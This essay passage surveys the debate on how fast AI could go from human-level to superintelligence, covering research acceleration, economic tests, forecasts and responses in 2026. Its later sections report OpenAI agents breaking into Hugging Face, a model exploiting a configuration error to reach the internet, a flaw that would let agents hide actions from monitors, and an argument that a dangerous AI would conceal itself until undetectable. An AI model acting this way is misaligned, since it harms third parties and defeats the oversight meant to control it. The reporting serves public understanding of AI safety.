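The pace of progress is a more direct test, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. People invented those models, so the acceleration doesn't show that AI is improving itself. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cautions that another possible jump,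 Anthropic's spring 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

METR has since tried to separate these causes using Anthropic's private data. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025, and guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse says Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could now be twice that of 2024–2025. If both figures are right, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast.

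This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter. Outsiders can't check it, because it depends on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own capability index. But METR had already challenged the company's claims in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the staff survey was too small and too crude.

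Still, a doubling could be a one-time increase in speed. For acceleration to continue, each gain in capability must speed research up by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see the difficulty growing, because each unit of progress now costs more research spending than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees about what will happen next, because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough. AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since solved one of mathematics' most famous open problems.

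Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, reach a less hopeful conclusion from the same idea. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples it can reach and leaves the rest. Progress jumps while the agent still has improvements within reach, then stops until someone builds a more capable agent. Researchers who see the jump could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

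METR tested AI agents on a problem where people had already found many of the easy gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that, by METR's estimate, each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Six AI models then each had up to $10,000, which would pay for a gain of about 4% by people, to improve an already highly optimised version. The Decoder describes AI's contributions so far as small.

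### Experiments, computing power and data

The prospect of vast numbers of automated researchers is a stronger argument for acceleration than AI's contributions so far. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that once AI becomes expert at AI research, one organisation could have the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, the Israeli news site Srugim reports in *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers"). They expect that within the next few years AI will automate projects that now take people months.

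But a million researchers may not achieve much without the computing power to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. If a company has enough chips for 1,000 large experiments a month, adding AI researchers doesn't let it run more. Better researchers might choose those experiments more wisely or learn more from small ones. How far thought can replace experiments is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the debate, and the one study the economists cite on it was inconclusive.

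Training needs computing power too, and some algorithms only work well on a large scale. The economists give an extreme example in which capability equals training computing multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training computing, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 changes nothing until the company buys more chips. Evidence suggests that past progress has favoured large models, though far less strictly than in this example. That may be because developers kept getting more chips and looked for algorithms that used them. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ones.

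AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, making one 100 times cheaper cuts the total by only about half. After that, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the process that AI hasn't improved. The economists expect such "growth spurts", especially where a computer can check immediately whether a change has helped.

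Researchers disagree about whether data will run short. One researcher the economists cite argues that most algorithmic progress has come from better data, such as better-filtered text and better practice tasks. Developers may be able to gain from filtering only once, but AI could help them produce more practice tasks. Other researchers think most improvements let developers get more out of the data they have, in which case data won't be the limit.

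More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. This could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not, but data centres take longer to build than software.

These limits matter especially for superintelligence, because it requires broad ability. The economists think progress is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of skills, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve rapidly at writing algorithms while its judgement in less well-defined fields improved slowly. The time until superintelligence would depend on the abilities that improve slowly, although AI with only the rapidly improving ones might already be dangerous.

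### How long the interval might be

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, depending on how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research. His model compares how much a gain in AI's research ability boosts later research with how much harder research becomes as AI advances. When the boost is larger, gains multiply from one generation of AI to the next. He assumes that human-level AI is halfway to the limit of current methods, that superintelligence is four-fifths of the way, and that an improvement takes six months to feed back into research.

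| Feedback from AI to research | Years until human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths and the positions of the marks himself, so none of the table's rows is a forecast. Between the first row and the last, stronger feedback makes the wait for human-level AI about 5 times shorter, but it makes the wait from there to superintelligence 160 times shorter. People who agree closely on when human-level AI will arrive may therefore disagree by decades about when superintelligence will follow.

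In the model, if each generation's gain is three times the previous one and a generation takes six months, adding researchers can't make gains grow faster than that unless it also shortens the cycle. When feedback first becomes strong enough for gains to multiply, they may grow too slowly to distinguish from ordinary progress.

Hardware can also lengthen the interval. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If developers reached human level with twice the computing it required, they would have to wait over 15 years for the rest, however quickly AI improved its own software. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown much faster, about 3.3-fold a year by an estimate that Cunningham and his co-authors cite. At that rate the wait would be a little over three years, or less if better algorithms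 reduced the requirement.

Some surveys have asked experts about the interval directly. AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers defined it as the time from when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers to when machines were vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance that this would take at most two years and a 60% chance that it would take at most 30. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom used an earlier starting point, when AI could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, and ended the interval when AI greatly surpassed everyone in most professions. Its median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for 30.

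On the illustrative scale, going from 100 to 1,000 in two years requires an average of 450 points a year, more than 100 times the starting speed. Doing it in thirty years requires only 30 points a year. So the typical respondent expected considerable acceleration but thought explosive acceleration unlikely. Both surveys took place before AI did much AI research. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a more recent survey of 25 AI experts. All but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but this result doesn't show how likely or how fast they thought it would be.

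*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives a much shorter interval. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent nine months later, in December. The scenario also has AI succeeding at 80% of 11-hour coding tasks by July 2026. Naam contrasts this with OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes for research tasks, but adds that the AI Futures Project thinks events are tracking the scenario more closely than the group expected.

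METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says he differs from the AI Futures Project on this, which implies that its forecast is higher. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts start from the present rather than from human-level AI. AI could automate its own research in 2027 and still take many years to become superintelligent if experiments or chips limit its progress.

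## Whether a long interval gives usable warning

A forecast of when AI will become vastly superhuman doesn't show whether anyone will be ready for it. AI first has to show a sign of danger. Enough people then have to accept it as a sign, and their response has to take effect. The warning is usable only if all of this happens before the danger arrives:

date of the sign + time to accept it + time to respond < date of the danger

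A long interval can give less usable warning than a short one if people take longer to agree about the warning sign and respond to it. If the danger comes five years after the sign, but people argue about the sign for three years and then need three more to pass and enforce a law, they are a year late. If the danger comes after only two years, but people agree within six months and can respond in a year, they have six months to spare. A response that slows AI development can also postpone the danger, which leaves time for other responses.

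### Whether people will agree on a sign

Yudkowsky (2017) thinks people won't agree in time. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

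Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student was afraid of looking foolish and took the others' calm as evidence that all was well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expected signs of progress towards general AI but none that would settle the matter, because experts can explain away any sign. When a program does something that seemed to require general intelligence, either AI has advanced or the task was easier than it looked. The second explanation is often right, because the tasks that programs master early tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated. Yudkowsky thought that people learned mostly about chess from Deep Blue's victory, but learned something about AI from AlphaGo's. He accepted that anyone could argue otherwise about AlphaGo,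 and that nobody knew after either victory how many years away general AI was.

Even people working on a technology can misjudge how far off it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. AI researchers have given very different dates depending on how the question was worded. In a survey that Yudkowsky cites, they gave machines an even chance of being able to do all human work within 121 years when asked about occupations, but within 44 years when asked about tasks.

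Katja Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. She describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real fire alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks people usually escape dangers because evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process, perhaps badly, but doesn't stop it.

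A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that Grace had only made the problem look worse, because if most risks have no natural alarm, people have to build one, and they rarely pay for that in advance. This is a fair point about how slowly people respond, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that opinion would stay about the same until very near the end.

Opinion has changed a lot. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published alongside their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 as of 2021, in 2037 as of 2022, and in 2033 as of 2023. No single alarm caused this change, so it looks like the gradual process Grace described. Yudkowsky can answer that he allowed for opinion to change shortly before the end, when the signs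 had become blatant. Whether he was wrong therefore depends on how near general AI is, which experts still dispute.

### Christiano's test

Christiano thought the world would not need an alarm, because powerful but limited AI would visibly change it before anything vastly superhuman existed. In 2018 he proposed a test for this, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

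World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. So even what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in the world economy. AI Impacts looked for cases in which output had doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the estimates for those periods are sparse.

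Christiano thought policymakers would have time to understand AI and react to it, but he didn't assume that people would respond well. He thought the whole process might take only a few years and could easily go wrong without preparation.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected economic output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so AI that sped up the design would barely change output. A dangerous AI might also wait to act until it could hide everything it was doing. If it could hide only 95%, it would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it. An earlier, weaker version might avoid whatever its operators would object to, and they would probably take this for good behaviour.

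Yudkowsky also doubted that visible change would lead to useful action. His example was Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves. Governments reacted, but in his view the US drug regulator still moved slowly, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves.

### What output and revenue show so far

World output has not come close to doubling in four years, let alone one. AI companies' revenue is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI was earning nearly $70 billion a year by late September. Reuters, citing one source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. Together, the two companies' revenue is about $135 billion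 a year, a little over 0.1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion.

AI's small effect on output so far is consistent with both a sudden jump and a gradual takeoff. People who expect a sudden jump think it supports them, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time for output to double over four years first. People who expect a gradual takeoff can answer that new technology always takes time to show up in output. Firms have to retrain workers and reorganise before they benefit, and their measured output may even fall while they do so.

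The test can also give a misleading answer. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a discussion post, argues that AI could improve steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until shortly before it transforms it. In a reply to the post, one reader worked through a simple case in which AI can replace people in any job, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Extending this to other rates, with human output constant, gives:

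| Yearly growth of AI output | Growth of total output in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 98%, or over 100% if human output grows a little | Slow |
| Fourfold | 50% | Fast |
| Tenfold | 12.5% | Fast |

AI output grows at a constant percentage rate in every row, without any sudden jump in the technology. In the fourfold case, total output grows by about 2%, 9% and 33% in the three years before the doubling begins. Someone watching only world output would notice nothing unusual until about two years before the economy doubled in a year.

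Revenue would give more notice. In early 2023, a supporter of the gradual view guessed that general-purpose AI would earn about $1 billion that year. If that was right, revenue has since grown more than fourfold a year. Another four or five years of such growth would lead to what the table calls a "fast" takeoff. But revenue is a poor substitute for output, and growth at that pace rarely lasts.

The same supporter proposed using revenue to compare the two views. Suppose that a jump, if one is coming, is equally likely at each tenfold step in yearly revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. Reaching $1 billion without a jump would rule out a third of that range. Reaching $135 billion without one rules out about 69%, which shifts the odds toward a gradual takeoff by a factor of about three.

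An opponent objected that expecting a jump doesn't commit anyone to a forecast of other software's revenue, just as the conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly a radioactive substance decays. The objection works for someone who thinks language models aren't an early form of the AI that will make the jump, but that person can't treat language models' revenue as a warning of the jump.

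Economic output might also fail to give warning, because people could lose the ability to stop AI before it makes the economy grow unusually fast. This could happen even in a takeoff that Christiano's test counts as slow.

### Animal-like AI as a warning

On the narrow-range view, most of the warning comes from AI at chimpanzee level, but it is hard to find anyone who used that warning at the time. The reader who judged GPT-2 to be roughly at chimpanzee level did so in 2023, four years after GPT-2 was released, when it already seemed primitive next to GPT-4.

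OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for almost nine months in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It wasn't acting on a concern that GPT-2 was about as intelligent as an animal and that AI smarter than humans might follow.

Even Yudkowsky, who was looking for signs of danger, thought in 2021 that GPT-3 and MuZero still lacked a chimpanzee's deeper intelligence. His alarm came from arguments about what AI would eventually become, which he had been making since long before either system existed. To argue that people should start work at once, he used a version of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with aliens due to land in thirty years. Someone worried about such a landing doesn't need to see a smaller spaceship first. But anyone who found such arguments unconvincing and waited for animal-level AI would probably have missed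 it.

### How long a law takes

The years since 2022 give partial evidence of how quickly people respond once AI is clearly capable. On the technical benchmarks that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used, AI went from the level of an average person to that of a domain expert in about two and a half years, from December 2022 to May 2025.

The European Union's AI Act took more than twice as long. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. By then, five years and three months had passed since the proposal, and fifteen months since the best models had reached domain experts' scores.

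Counting from 2021 is somewhat unfair, because the original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, as such models became prominent. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives about three years and eight months, which is still longer than AI took to get from the level of an average person to that of an expert. But the EU already had a draft law to amend when ChatGPT appeared, so a government that starts with nothing might take longer.

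### What people did in 2026

Companies can act faster than legislatures, but even the company best placed to notice a warning sign can be slow to recognise it. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

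*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

This time it ordered teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a common program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so for months the fix protected hardly anyone.

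OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that its agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while evading its monitors. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

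Calls to slow the whole industry had less effect. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

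On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump issued a related executive order the same day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

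The accord got deadlines only on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these commitments limits how quickly a company may develop more capable AI.

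The officials also repeated their view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but the discoveries are the kind of sign Yudkowsky had in mind, because the people who would have to respond can argue that they don't call for urgent action.

A sudden danger might be easier to act on than a gradual one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a discussion post, compares sudden AI danger with the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, and with the particle collider at CERN. In both cases the danger would begin at one moment, and people could ask for proof of safety beforehand. The post suggests that people would probably halt an AI project with such a threshold if the arguments for danger were clear enough. Both projects went ahead, so the examples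 show only that people checked for danger first. Still, gradual progress in AI has no equally obvious stopping point, so a longer interval may produce a weaker response.

### Late success or little change

On a hopeful reading of 2026, warnings worked, though late. OpenAI stopped training twice, and within twelve weeks of the Hugging Face attack six companies had agreed to outside audits. Independent evaluators have also begun to find problems that OpenAI missed. This response was much quicker than the EU's, which took five years. It suggests that people who argue about benchmarks for years can act within weeks once AI does visible damage.

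On a pessimistic reading, little changed. OpenAI's pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the August one covered only part of its training. Epoch's index usually rises 14 points a year, so even if every company had stopped completely for 25 days, progress would have been delayed by only about one point. By November a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was tied for first on the index. The American accord is voluntary, and its signatories had until the end of December just to hire an auditor.

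The hopeful reading is right that when agents escape from a test environment, their makers can find and fix the flaw that let them out, as they did in 2026 before anything worse happened. But the pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth about superintelligence, because none of these responses has delayed it much or shown that people could control it.

Incidents also give warning only if people notice them. In an early review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers told Reuters that they hadn't verified this.
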